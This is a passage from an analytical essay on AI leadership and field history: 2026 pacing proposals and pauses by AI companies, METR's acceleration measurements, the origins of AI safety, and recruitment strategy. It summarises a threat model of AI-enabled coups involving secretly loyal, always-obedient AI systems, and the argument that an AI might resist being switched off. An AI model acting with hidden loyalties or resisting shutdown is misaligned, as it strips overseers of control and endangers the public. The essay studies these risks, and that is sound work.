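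Most of these ideas were already circulating. According to Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes*, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had proposed in July an industry body that would test models before release and could eventually coordinate a slowdown. The same month, Musk had suggested that rival companies review one another's models. Altman said that pacing had been a main topic at OpenAI for weeks. Infobae's *Sam Altman dice que hay dos formas de que la IA termine* (2026) cites a Wired report that OpenAI had been asking lawmakers whether a coordinated pause would break antitrust law. If Amodei had written nothing, someone else in a similar position would probably have proposed something similar within months.

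Amodei's record also suggests that events mattered more than his character. In an earlier essay he called even a substantial slowdown fundamentally untenable, and in September he wrote that a pause had made little sense in 2023. He came to a different conclusion after the summer's incidents, though his job had not changed.

Amodei added a commitment that a rival could copy. The employees who signed the letter could ask for outside evaluators but had no authority to let them in. Amodei had that authority and committed to using it, and Altman promised the same within hours. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) reported that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators and noted that the White House accord advocated similar steps across the industry. His influence on the accord, which is unenforceable, is harder to judge. Trump's government helped arrange it about two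 weeks after Trump rejected a slowdown, but in the meantime OpenAI had suffered another incident and stopped training its best models.

Neither Altman nor Musk accepted the whole plan. Musk wrote only that "Dario is right", and Altman, according to Infobae, disputed that companies needed an antitrust exemption before starting. Governments were less receptive. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto quotes Trump as saying "whoever wins AI wins" and China's *Global Times* as calling the proposal an attempt to curb Chinese AI.

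### Has anything slowed down?

On 5 November METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported on research inside Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the scores of Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI itself. The result shows how much development had sped up, but not that Amodei's call to slow down failed, because most of the period came before it.

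At the end of November, Amodei said that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Lotz (2026) adds in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that after training any model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it in research on making later models more capable. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), dozens of engineers had moved to safety, security and related work, and more than 100 other employees were following.

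The delay is small compared with the acceleration. Even if all progress at Anthropic stopped for six weeks, a year at 1.9 times the old pace would still produce as much progress as about 1.7 years at the old pace (1.9 × 46/52). Amodei acknowledged that smaller research projects continued, so progress did not stop completely.

Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). A company that delays alone can hold back the frontier by no more than its lead over its nearest rival. If Anthropic would otherwise have reached some capability two weeks before that rival, a six-week delay at Anthropic holds back the frontier by only two weeks, because the rival then gets there first.

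Amodei seems to have sped up the adoption of outside evaluators and used his authority to delay one model. There is little sign yet that he has changed the pace of the industry. That could change if Congress passes the law he now proposes, which would include a speed limit on recursive self-improvement.

### How much freedom do executives have?

Many people think competition leaves the head of an AI company very little choice, because a chief executive who slows down too much loses customers, staff and investors, and a less cautious company takes the lead. Ngo made a similar point in 2018 about executives who depend on their users' trust. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* argues that scientific rivals may restrain themselves but commercial rivals rarely do, and gives the example of Boeing, which hid limitations of its 737 Max while trying to catch up with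 Airbus.

The pauses of 2026 are evidence against the strongest version of this view. OpenAI said its September pause came at a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), but the company survived it. Anthropic announced its delay less than two weeks after its shares began trading. Yet both pauses lasted only weeks, and OpenAI complained that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards.

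Amodei thinks competition can also help. He says that when recruits tell other companies they chose Anthropic for a responsible practice, those companies soon take more interest in it. He admits that this "Race to the Top" works best if Anthropic is ahead, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic therefore pushes its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better practices. He believes even the best practices are inadequate, and if so, improving them doesn't justify the faster race to superintelligence. Whether Anthropic's leaders have made the world safer depends largely on how much of each race would have happened without them.

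But competition mainly limits an executive's freedom to slow down, and does much less to stop someone from misusing a powerful system the company already has. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued that advanced AI could let a few people, or even one, seize control of a country. Coups have always needed soldiers and officials to take part, and their ability to refuse has been an important safeguard. AI systems that can do their work would remove that safeguard.

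Suppose an illegal order succeeds only if ten people carry it out, and each is independently 80% likely to obey. The chance that all ten obey is 11%. If AI systems that always obey replace eight of them, the chance rises to 64%.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar were most worried about AI systems that are loyal to an institution's leaders rather than to the institution, systems with secret loyalties, and exclusive access to the most capable models. They proposed that developers train models to refuse to help with coups, that auditors search for hidden loyalties, and that several independent groups have access to the strongest systems. The coups they describe require AI far more capable and reliable than today's, and soldiers and officials whom AI had not replaced could still resist.

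The same reasoning applies inside a company. OpenAI's employees could force Altman's return in 2023 because nobody else could do their work. In METR's report, Anthropic staff with access to the company's most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. Such estimates are unreliable, and people still made the most important contributions. But if AI takes over most of the research, staff who threaten to resign will have much less power. A chief executive will then be more like Jones and Olken's autocrats without parties, and it will matter more who holds the job.

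In September, Altman named his two main fears as losing control of AI and concentrated power, in which one person or company uses a very powerful AI to impose its view of the world on everyone else. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, supported slowing down as long as a handful of organisations didn't control the process. Government oversight raises the same problem. Freedom Bunker reports that Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objected that Amodei had written at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who could shut it down.

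Some ways of slowing down could concentrate power further. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports Musk's view that research was unlikely to slow but companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Anthropic has paused general releases of new frontier models, and the acceleration METR measured came from unreleased models. If a company delays only the release of its most capable systems, the people who run it still have them, whereas delaying training would hold back insiders as well as the public.

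## Would AI safety have arisen without its founders?

The executives who argued about slowing down in 2026 were using ideas that a small group of mostly young amateurs began developing around 2000. Many of that group are still active, and people in AI safety disagree about whether anyone else would have started the field. This history is a useful test of the keystone and ecosystem claims because much of the record is public, from old mailing lists to emails between the founders of AI companies.

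### From a warning to a field

In 1960 the American mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in the journal *Science* that machines might act too fast for people to intervene, so people had better be sure they really wanted what they told a machine to do. Arthur Samuel, who had taught a computer to play draughts, published a refutation there a few months later. In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine cleverer than any person could design even better machines, causing an "intelligence explosion". He called such a machine the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. In 1993 Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist, predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years and doubted anyone could confine it.

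None of them turned the warning into a field. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who read Vinge as a teenager, at first wanted to bring about superhuman AI as soon as possible. He co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000 for that purpose, but turned to safety at about the same time. The Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom, who began worrying about the dangers as a student or soon after, founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. Both took part in the Extropians mailing list, where people discussed how technology might transform human life. Discussion later moved to Yudkowsky's own list, SL4, and then to the blogs Overcoming Bias and LessWrong.

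The founders developed the warning into arguments that others could criticise and extend. Bostrom argued that a highly intelligent machine could have almost any goal, and Yudkowsky argued that a simple instruction would leave out most of what people value. A machine can reach almost any goal more easily if it has more resources and nobody switches it off. A machine with a harmless-sounding goal might therefore resist its makers without any malice.

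AI safety began to attract money and institutions in about 2014, when Bostrom published *Superintelligence*. In January 2015 a conference in Puerto Rico brought safety advocates together with leading AI researchers, and Elon Musk gave $10 million for research grants. DeepMind set up a safety team, and the University of California, Berkeley, opened a research centre. Effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good, began urging people to enter the field. The founders had supplied the arguments and many of the first recruits, and the new funders paid for salaries, doctoral places and computing power.

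### Why no professor did it

Around the end of 2025, Wei Dai, a computer engineer who took part in the early discussions, asked why nobody with established credentials had founded the field after Vinge's essay. Students and other young people had founded it instead, which suggested to him that its founding required a rare combination of circumstances. Vinge was a professor of computer science, but as far as Wei Dai knows, he never joined the early mailing lists.

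Wei Dai's own history suggests one reason, which is that people who worry about the same danger can all leave it to someone else. In 1994, when he was in his first year at college, a novel by Vinge made him worry about an AI takeover. He assumed that plenty of smarter people would work on the problem, so he went into cryptography.

Other people had the standing to start a field but didn't. In 2000 Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, warned a large audience in *Wired* magazine that robots and other new technologies might make people extinct. He proposed giving up some research, and his article didn't lead to a research programme on AI safety. In 2008 and 2009 a panel of leading AI researchers considered the long-term risks and reported general scepticism about an intelligence explosion. By then the founders had been making their case for years, so it seems unlikely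 that established researchers would soon have made it without them.

Richard Ngo replied that young people and outsiders usually pioneer new fields, because older researchers have more to lose and think within existing assumptions. Wei Dai answered that established researchers had founded cryptography, game theory and the theory of computation. But his examples are mixed. Alan Turing was in his early twenties when he described his universal machine, and the people who published public-key cryptography included Merkle, who was a student, and Diffie, who had no permanent university post.

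Ngo also thought that the seven years from 1993 to 2000 were not a very long gap. If the field was possible from 1993, a seven-year wait suggests a yearly chance of about one in seven that somebody would start it. At that rate, there was an 88% chance that someone else would have started it by 2014 if its founders hadn't. If the field was possible from Good's paper in 1965, the wait was 35 years, and a yearly chance of one in 35 lowers that figure to 33%. One case can't establish a rate, and the chance surely rose after 2012, when neural networks began to win image-recognition contests. So the field would very probably exist by now even without its founders. But a field that began in 2014 would have been too late to influence the founders of DeepMind, who started their company in 2010.

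### Do the founders still think best?

Ngo divided the people in the field into four waves. He warned that his list rested on fuzzy intuitions, gossip and other unreliable sources.

| Wave | When they entered | Some of Ngo's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Founders | Before about 2015, setting up the first institutions and ideas | Yudkowsky, Bostrom, Robin Hanson, Wei Dai, Shane Legg |
| Old guard | Before about 2015, joining or supporting the founders | Paul Christiano, Chris Olah |
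| Safety scalers | About 2015 to 2020 | John Wentworth, Beth Barnes, Ngo himself |
| Newcomers | Since about 2020 | Leo Gao, Marius Hobbhahn |

He kept finding that his most insightful conversations were with people who had been in the field from the start. He thought Yudkowsky was still the person most able to make the public take alignment seriously, although many others could in principle have written a similar article or book. These views were part of a broader change in his thinking about whether early success comes from skill.

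If he is right, that needs explaining. Suppose the first wave had 50 people and later waves had 950. If ability were distributed the same way in every wave, the best person in the field would have only a 5% chance of coming from the first. Ngo and others in the discussion offered several explanations that do not require the founders to be irreplaceable.

Timing may partly explain how AI safety arose. Blogging was new, and it let a scattered group of people find each other and sharpen their ideas together in a way that is hard to repeat. If so, the period shaped the founders as much as they shaped the field, as Herbert Spencer would have argued.

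Another explanation is that founders look brilliant because everyone else is working with concepts they created. One participant had run about eight retreats for some 60 people in 2022 and 2023, and could judge how well at least half of them understood alignment. Only two met his standard, a clear grasp of the field's core ideas. Since early members of the field developed many of those ideas, they would do well on such a test. Later entrants may also do their best work on subjects the founders neglected. Olah, for example, more or less founded the study of the internal mechanisms of neural networks.

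One participant suspected that luck helped decide who entered the field, and he pointed to social contagion. About a dozen people who attended one college between 2017 and 2020 now work full-time in AI safety, far more than from other colleges at the same university. They probably became interested through each other. If so, equally able students at the other colleges could have done the work but never met the right people, and later recruits were more replaceable than they seem. He thought there might have been less contagion before 2017.

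The field may also attract different people now that it offers careers. Ngo suspected that people who could found a movement had gone elsewhere, and another participant thought social and financial pressure pushed original thinkers towards mainstream views. In *Prometheus's Shortform*, Prometheus describes entering the field two months before ChatGPT made AI a household topic. Prometheus enjoys fields "where almost nothing has been figured out", hates prestige, and almost immediately felt too late. Someone like that might have been a founder in 2005 but would be less likely to apply for a fellowship today.

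Testing people on questions outside their field would help show whether they have general ability or only an advantage in that field. One participant believed that people who took AI risk seriously early also tended to take COVID seriously in February 2020, but he added that habitual pessimism might explain both. Nobody in the discussion offered a count that included the pessimists' false alarms.

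### A world in which nobody worried

In 2025 David Manheim, who works on catastrophic risks, described an imaginary world in which Yudkowsky never talked to Bostrom, Demis Hassabis or Sam Altman. In that world, DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic don't exist. Google, Microsoft and some Chinese companies quietly develop AI as a tool for office work. Nobody talks about general intelligence, and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, is used for traffic routing and advertising auctions instead of televised Go matches.

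The first large language models appear in 2021 as a dull cloud service. Companies see little reason to use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which means paying people to rate a model's answers and training the model on the ratings, so the models stay cruder. When the models fail, vendors install dashboards and advertise "variance control". Models reach the size of GPT-3.5 only in 2025, but computing power is much cheaper by then, so companies catch up within about three years. By the time anyone thinks safety is urgent, it is probably too late.

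Manheim presented this as a story, not as evidence. He argued that people who blame Yudkowsky for starting the AI race assume the alternative was a slower race. He thought that without the safety community, somebody would still have noticed, though later, that larger models work better, and progress would then have been faster and less careful.

But the story removes far more than Yudkowsky's influence. In it, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, and Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the leading AI textbook, never worry either, and nobody takes human-level AI seriously outside science fiction. Russell's textbook discussed what would happen if AI succeeded in 1995, before Yudkowsky had published anything on the subject. A test of the keystone claim should remove Yudkowsky but keep people like Russell.

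One commenter guessed that even without Yudkowsky, Bostrom or any direct replacement, the world of 2025 would look much the same. AI would be perhaps six months to a year behind and led by different companies and people, with less attention to catastrophe and less alignment research. Thinking machines already appeared in introductory philosophy classes and many films. Chess computers were famous, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec had published forecasts of when computers would match people. Yudkowsky had helped founders meet funders, but other people were pursuing similar opportunities. Manheim replied that technology is less predetermined than the commenter assumed, citing solar power, which he said was neglected for decades despite being feasible.

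The early history of large models gives a rough idea of how long the delay might have been.

| Date | Company | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| January 2017 | Google | Trained language models with up to 137 billion parameters, using only a small part of the network for each word |
| December 2017 | Baidu | Reported that errors fall predictably as models and datasets grow |
| February 2019 | OpenAI | Announced GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters |
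| August 2019 | Nvidia | Trained a version of GPT-2 with 8.3 billion |
| October 2019 | Google | Released T5, with 11 billion |
| January 2020 | Google | Described Meena, a chatbot with 2.6 billion |
| February 2020 | Microsoft | Announced a model with 17 billion |
| May 2020 | OpenAI | Published GPT-3, with 175 billion |

Companies without safety-minded founders were clearly pursuing the same approach. Their work was not fully independent, since Nvidia copied OpenAI's design and Dario Amodei had once worked at Baidu. GPT-3 was ten times as large as Microsoft's model, which suggests OpenAI was perhaps one to three years ahead. The low end matches the commenter's guess, and the high end matches Manheim's story, in which models reach the size of GPT-3.5 about three years late.

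The commenter and Manheim agree that there would have been less work on safety without the field's founders. The ecosystem claim therefore fits the timing of large models fairly well, because other companies would probably have built them within a few years, but it fits less well with how their makers thought about them.

### Would companies and governments have acted anyway?

A more thorough sceptic argued in 2026 that the AI safety movement had changed little. Films such as *2001* and *The Terminator* had already spread the fear of hostile machines, and the Pope and the United Nations might have spoken out about AI anyway. The sceptic also argued that companies would have studied how their models work internally because customers do not want a black box. The Australian government seemed more concerned with fake pornography and jobs than with extinction when it decided to create an AI safety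 institute.

Defenders listed government safety institutes, independent evaluators such as METR, and training programmes that the movement had helped to staff. Another reader pointed out that listing these activities doesn't show that they reduce the danger or that they depended on the movement.

Differences between companies are better evidence. If customer demand explained research into how models work internally, all the large AI companies should do a fair amount of it. One defender counted citations to recent papers on the subject and found Anthropic and Google DeepMind ahead of OpenAI, with everyone else far behind. The search was quick and its criteria were rough, but the ranking fits the companies' origins better than their wealth, since Meta has plenty of money and was still far behind. Part of the difference may exist because researchers who care about safety choose to work together.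 Without Anthropic, some of them would have done similar work elsewhere.

Science fiction alone doesn't adequately explain why the field arose. *2001* came out in 1968, and more than thirty years passed before anyone founded an organisation to work on AI safety.

Governments would certainly have regulated AI in some form. The European Commission's first draft of its AI Act, in April 2021, set rules for uses such as hiring and policing but contained no specific rules for general-purpose models. Legislators added duties for the most capable models later, after ChatGPT made them famous. This suggests that without the founders, governments would have started with bias, privacy and product safety, and addressed catastrophic risks only after a powerful system or a serious accident drew their attention to them.

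### How the AI companies began

The Spectator's *The end is nigh* credits Yudkowsky with a role in introducing DeepMind's founders to their first funder. They approached that funder, Peter Thiel, at a 2010 conference that Yudkowsky's institute organised. Thiel had also supported the institute, and Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel Thinks the Antichrist Is Someone Like This AI Doomer* calls him at least partly responsible for Yudkowsky's career. In 2025 Thiel said Yudkowsky was the kind of person who might be the Antichrist, because Yudkowsky wants to stop science.

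The introduction mattered because few investors in 2010 would have paid for research into human-level AI. DeepMind's ambition probably did not depend on Yudkowsky, because Shane Legg, one of its founders, has said that a book by Kurzweil convinced him that human-level AI was coming. Without the conference, he and Hassabis would have kept looking for money, and it is unclear how long that would have taken.

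The evidence on OpenAI is more direct. The Spectator quotes Altman as saying that Yudkowsky was "critical in the decision" to start the company, and Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* traces OpenAI's founding to the "doomer" canon. But Altman said this in 2023, in a message where he also credited Yudkowsky with doing more than anyone to speed up human-level AI. He may partly have been teasing a critic.

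Documents from 2015 are more reliable. In February, Altman recommended Bostrom's book in a blog post about the dangers of superhuman AI. In May, he wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so someone other than Google should do it first. He justified OpenAI with an argument from replaceability, that the technology would come anyway and people could only change who owned it.

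Amodei and other former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who led Anthropic's first funding round, says the founders could easily have raised as much elsewhere, perhaps on better terms. He has an interest in thinking so, but other companies that split from OpenAI attracted ordinary investors. The people were probably harder to replace than the money. Several of Anthropic's founders had long been involved with the effective altruist and rationalist communities, and worry about AI was a large part of why they left OpenAI.

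### Alignment researchers and ChatGPT

In *What just happened?*, Ngo (2026), who joined OpenAI in 2021, argues that alignment researchers did much to speed up AI as well as to start companies. At OpenAI, Amodei pushed to scale GPT-1 up into GPT-2 and GPT-3, arguing partly that alignment research needed more capable models. Christiano, Amodei and others developed RLHF and applied it to language models, which led to InstructGPT in 2022. Several alignment researchers also worked on WebGPT, a model that could browse the internet, because they hoped it would be more honest. A former colleague described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web".

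Christiano has replied that RLHF was not very important to ChatGPT's success, because training on examples of good conversations would have worked about as well. Ngo answers with OpenAI's finding that people preferred a small InstructGPT model to a GPT-3 model more than 100 times its size. But that GPT-3 model had not been trained on good examples, so the comparison doesn't settle the matter. When OpenAI compared the two methods in models of equal size, RLHF still did better, but by a smaller margin. So RLHF probably made ChatGPT better, but some chatbot would probably have caught the public's attention even without RLHF, since Google had already built one, Meena.

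Ngo expects that the ChatGPT team justified the launch by thinking that someone else would do it if they didn't. He objects that the likeliest rivals also employed researchers who wanted to make AI safe and were telling themselves the same thing. The problem is the same as in the earlier example of the two funders, except that it concerns harm rather than money. If three groups will each release a product unless another does so first, each can truthfully claim that its own release makes no difference. But if all three had held back, the product might have come years later. The length of the delay would have depended on companies outside the safety community, and the table of early models suggests that they would have released a similar product within a few years.

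### Whether it made matters better or worse

The founders could have had a very large effect on AI without having a good one. Yudkowsky himself wrote that OpenAI's launch "trashed humanity's chances of survival". Others think companies whose founders fear AI are better than the alternative. One reader had expected human-level AI to come from finance or companies with no interest in safety, and thought the actual leaders were a clear improvement.

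That depends on whether companies keep their founders' attitudes. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose* contrasts Anthropic's early reluctance to encourage excitement about giant models with February 2026, when investors valued the company at $380 billion and its work on coding agents was approaching AI that improves itself. But Anthropic and OpenAI paused some of their work later that year.

Some alignment researchers defended faster progress as a way to reduce overhang, a stock of unused computing power or money that allows sudden progress later. If the first dangerous AI system costs $1 billion to train, many companies could quickly build one ten times as large. If it costs $10 billion, a system ten times as large would cost $100 billion, which hardly any company could afford. Christiano therefore argued that spending more now would make later progress slower and less abrupt.

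*What just happened?* objects that people applied this reasoning to whichever input they wanted to increase, and assumed that some other shortage would hold AI back. The AI boom also increased the supply of computing power. That growth in supply weakens Manheim's story, in which chips become cheap and plentiful without the boom that paid for them. Ngo cites an estimate that AI investment made up 39% of American economic growth in the first nine months of 2025. But he doesn't claim to know that speeding up AI was bad for the world. He is confident only that people who tend to achieve the opposite of their aims should not have great power.

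The disagreement depends partly on which years are useful for safety research. Suppose that in our world, impressive models appear in 2022 and dangerous ones in 2030, while in a world without the founders they appear in 2027 and 2032. The second world has two more years in total but three fewer in which researchers can study impressive models. That trade is better if safety research is mostly theory, and worse if it needs experiments on capable systems. The first world also has more researchers ready to do the work because of the founders.

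Even good estimates of each effect might not settle whether the founders reduced the risk overall. Suppose they lowered the risk of a catastrophe by 5 percentage points through research and more careful companies, and raised it by 4 points by speeding up the race, for a net reduction of 1 point. If the first effect was actually just a quarter smaller, at 3.75 points, they raised the risk overall.

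### What the archives could show

Some of these disagreements are about facts recorded at the time. Early mailing list archives show who was discussing AI risk before Yudkowsky and Bostrom became well known. Someone who reached similar conclusions without reading either of them, and was ready to work on the problem, would be strong evidence that a replacement existed. Such people are hard to find after about 2010, because almost anyone interested in the subject would have encountered the founders' writing. Chinese researchers are not an independent test either, since a translation of *Superintelligence* appeared in China in 2015.

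DeepMind's correspondence with investors in 2010 would show whether anyone besides Thiel was close to investing. The emails between Altman and Musk already show that fear of Google's AI was a motive for founding OpenAI, but they don't show whether the two men would have started a rival laboratory for commercial reasons alone.

Google's internal records from 2017 to 2022 would be the most useful evidence of how much the safety community sped up AI. If managers had approved much larger models and a public chatbot before they saw GPT-3, OpenAI brought these forward by months. If they had rejected both as too expensive or too risky for the company's reputation, these could have arrived several years later without OpenAI.

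## What follows for building a field

People who want AI safety to grow have to decide how to recruit long before historians can see Google's records. Field-building means recruiting, training, funding and connecting people so that a field can do more or better work. A narrow strategy is to look for a few exceptional people and tell them exactly what people in the field believe, even if that puts most others off. A broad strategy is to fund courses, student groups, fellowships and conferences, and to rely on some of the many people who take part turning out to be good.

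When Richard Ngo debated Ben Pace in 2018, Ngo wanted a broad and diverse community, while Pace wanted a smaller and more committed one. Ngo pointed out that some people, himself included, would do well in a doctoral programme or run an excellent policy group, but couldn't teach themselves research from scratch or found a start-up. He thought the field should offer them a standard way in. By about the end of 2025, he had lost interest in recruiting large numbers of people and hoping it would turn out well. He had come to believe that impact really is heavy-tailed, and wanted to aim only for the very best people.

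### Heavy tails can favour a wide search

If a few people produce most of the progress, it seems obvious that a field should look for those few and ignore the rest. But in a Pareto distribution, the expected best of n people grows roughly as n^(1/α). If a field recruits k times as many people, and everyone's quality falls to a fraction q of what it was, its expected best changes by this factor:

k^(1/α) × q

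Suppose a field quadruples its intake, but everyone's work becomes half as good, perhaps because mentors have less time for each person.

| α | Change in the expected best |
|---|---|
| 1.16 | 1.65 times |
| 1.5 | 1.26 times |
| 2 | no change |
| 3 | 0.79 times |

The more a field's progress depends on a few exceptional people, the more it gains from a wide search, because a small sample rarely includes them.

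It is also pessimistic to assume that everyone's quality halves. If 300 weaker people join 100 strong ones without disturbing their work, the best of the 400 can't be worse than the best of the original 100. A narrow search therefore improves the best result only if the field can recognise the best people in advance and give them more support, or if a crowd makes their work worse.

Suppose one of 1,000 applicants would become an outstanding researcher. A programme can fully support 50 people, or give 200 people a quarter as much each, in which case the outstanding one would achieve half as much. If the programme picks at random, it has a 5% chance of including that person among 50 and a 20% chance among 200, so supporting 200 is twice as good on average, even after halving the result. But if the selectors are skilled enough to raise those chances to 60% and 80%, supporting 50 is better, because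 halving 80% leaves 40%, which is less than 60%.

Real selectors probably fall somewhere in between. The citation studies found lasting differences between physicists, but luck had more influence on the success of any single paper. A long record is therefore much better evidence than one success, and a narrow search should work better among experienced researchers than among students, although experienced researchers have usually settled into another field.

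People who select applicants also favour those they know. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* (2025), Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had recently vetted applicants for a new team, says it is far easier to take on an acquaintance than "a random person from the internet". Selectors may think they are choosing for talent when they are partly choosing friends of the field's members.

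### The case for staying small

Ngo thinks that few people who need a softened message, or need to see respectable people join first, can think clearly about AI risk, and that clear thinking is what the field lacks most. One participant in the same discussion agreed, saying that none of the people whose work they most admired had needed outreach. In that participant's experience, groups that simply met to work on a problem did more good than workshops, which did more than big conferences or introductory university programmes.

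But a list of admired people who joined the field unprompted leaves out able people who would have joined if somebody had persuaded them. Ngo himself wrote that he needed a lot of social proof before he joined, and that he was lucky to meet people who changed how he thought.

Another participant agreed that a few people make most of the intellectual progress and that the field shouldn't water down its message, but still wanted to spread that message widely. Picking out the best people takes a lot of resources and is error-prone, whereas putting an accurate account of the problem in front of many people can take few. Spreading the message would also make able people who lack confidence less likely to doubt their own good ideas after talking to someone misinformed. A demanding message can reach a large audience, as Yudkowsky's free online essays did.

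John Wentworth thinks that recruiting too widely has already damaged alignment research. In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), he compares most of the field to a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there. Wentworth imagines two newcomers. Alice spends a few months on a hard problem, realises that she is getting nowhere, and moves into policy. Bob chooses an easier problem and produces something tangible that has no bearing on humanity's survival, so his funders keep paying him. After this happens enough times, most of the people left in the field are working on whatever is easy. Others never properly start on the hard problem. When they don't see a way into it within seconds, they turn to something easier and justify the choice afterwards.

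Wentworth mainly blames student clubs in the effective altruism movement, which he says supplied ordinary science and engineering undergraduates. He thinks progress on the hard problems takes roughly the skill and technical knowledge of a physics postdoc. He would recruit people at that level and keep them in a mostly separate community, so that they don't take up the existing field's fashions.

His account of who was joining may be wrong. MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with experienced mentors, replied that only about 20% of participants in its last four rounds were undergraduates, and about half of those it accepted were working professionals. Another critic pointed out that theorists disagree about which problems are the hard ones, so a researcher who refuses to be distracted may spend years on the wrong one.

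The AI researcher Leo Gao replied that most work in any field is poor, and that popularity had been a bad guide in AI before. Many academics disliked GPT-2, and when OpenAI's paper on how performance improves with scale came out, hardly anyone noticed it. He thought interpretability, the study of how models work internally, might turn out to be similarly important. Wentworth agreed that interpretability could plausibly be on track if the field had about ten times as long as it seems to have.

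Even if Wentworth is right about Alice and Bob, their story doesn't fully support his remedy. Funders who drop Alice for having nothing to show would also drop a physicist who needed three years to make progress. Wentworth expects physicists to see how to proceed sooner, but his main evidence is his impression of people at ILIAD, a theory conference. The story is a better argument for longer grants with fewer conditions. The respondent from MATS wanted something similar, so that some researchers could explore for one or two years without justifying themselves every six months.

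Even a field that wants only physicists needs to give them somewhere to work. A physics doctoral student who read Wentworth's article seemed to be the sort of person he wanted. The student was willing to work for little money but knew of nothing to join except MATS, and feared ending up working on easy problems there instead of important ones. Some readers recommended MATS for its mentors, while another warned that it would use up the student's energy and create pressure to do fashionable work.

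### The multiplier argument

Asya Bergal makes the opposite case in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026). She works at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the field's main funder. Her team of 11 tries to increase the number of able people working to prevent global catastrophes, mostly from AI, and gave away more than $150 million in 2025.

Bergal starts with the multiplier argument. If you spend a little time persuading an equally talented friend to devote a career to a problem, you nearly double your lifetime impact. She identifies two premises, that the time would not have been better spent on your own work and that it is feasible to persuade people as talented as you. Her evidence mostly concerns the second.

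The argument also assumes that the friend would not have joined anyway. Suppose ten people say that a programme brought them into the field, and each then works in it for 30 years. The programme appears to have added 300 years of work. But if each of them had a 70% chance of joining two years later without it, the programme added only 10.4 years per person (0.3 × 30 + 0.7 × 2), or 104 in all. If only the next five years matter, it added 29 years rather than the apparent 50. Bringing people in sooner therefore accounts for more of the benefit when time is short.

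The career someone would leave to join the field also matters. One reader asked why somebody who had spent ten years feeding the homeless should move to AI safety. Another replied that not everyone should, but said they knew two doctors with strong public health backgrounds who now do exceptional work on AI risk.

Broad recruitment also depends on a few unusual people. MATS began as a side project of full-time students at Stanford. Bergal thinks many new hires at the leading safety organisations could found or help to start such programmes, and would do more good that way. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the non-profit Redwood Research, agreed that people who could do this should strongly consider it, but didn't know how many could. One reader proposed making the attempt less frightening by paying people $2,000 to $5,000 a month if they try, fail and can't find another decent job.

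### What 329 people said had influenced them

Bergal's main evidence is a 2023 survey of 329 people who were working on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. The survey asked them to list the four most important influences on their careers, without suggesting any. Of those who answered, 60% named at least one programme or organisation that her team was funding.

| Influence | Share who listed it |
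|---|---|
| University groups | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours, the careers charity | 20% |
| Effective altruism conferences | 12% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing | 11% |
| Will MacAskill's writing | 5% |
| Nick Bostrom's writing | 4% |

The survey gives some support to both strategies. Almost as many people named one man's writing as a series of conferences, but more than twice as many named university groups, which have depended on many organisers. Bergal has seen the same pattern elsewhere. A few books, blogs and videos attract most of the audience, so most authors should expect few readers, whereas a workshop can change careers without being exceptionally good.

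Bergal warns that the sample was not representative. Her team found respondents partly through the organisations whose influence it wanted to measure, and people may have thought of those organisations because their funder was asking. The answers also mostly reflect events from 2020 to 2022.

The main problem is that the survey asked only people who had stayed in the field, and a larger or better sample would not solve it. The survey can't show how many others attended the same groups and lost interest, or how many decided that the field was a cult and avoided it. A course that 25 respondents credit may have had 50 students or 5,000. Respondents also can't observe what they would have done otherwise, or whether their work is reducing the danger.

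The interviews Bergal collected show how different the effects can be. Marius Hobbhahn says that Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, "definitely wouldn't exist without MATS". Catherine Brewer, who works on AI governance at Coefficient Giving, thinks friends at Oxford got her to take AI safety seriously perhaps six months sooner. Her colleague Julian Hazell would probably have found his way into the field eventually. Hobbhahn may be describing a trajectory change, although somebody else might have started similar tests. Brewer and Hazell are mostly describing acceleration.

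Competitive programmes could measure this better. Transformer reports that applications to MATS rose about twentyfold in three years, and that getting in is now nearly as hard as getting into Harvard. The programme must be turning away many people who are almost as good as those it accepts. If MATS chose among borderline applicants by lottery and checked on all of them three years later, it would learn how many of those it rejected had entered the field anyway. The lottery wouldn't show whether it was good for the world that people entered the field.

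### Whether recruitment has done harm

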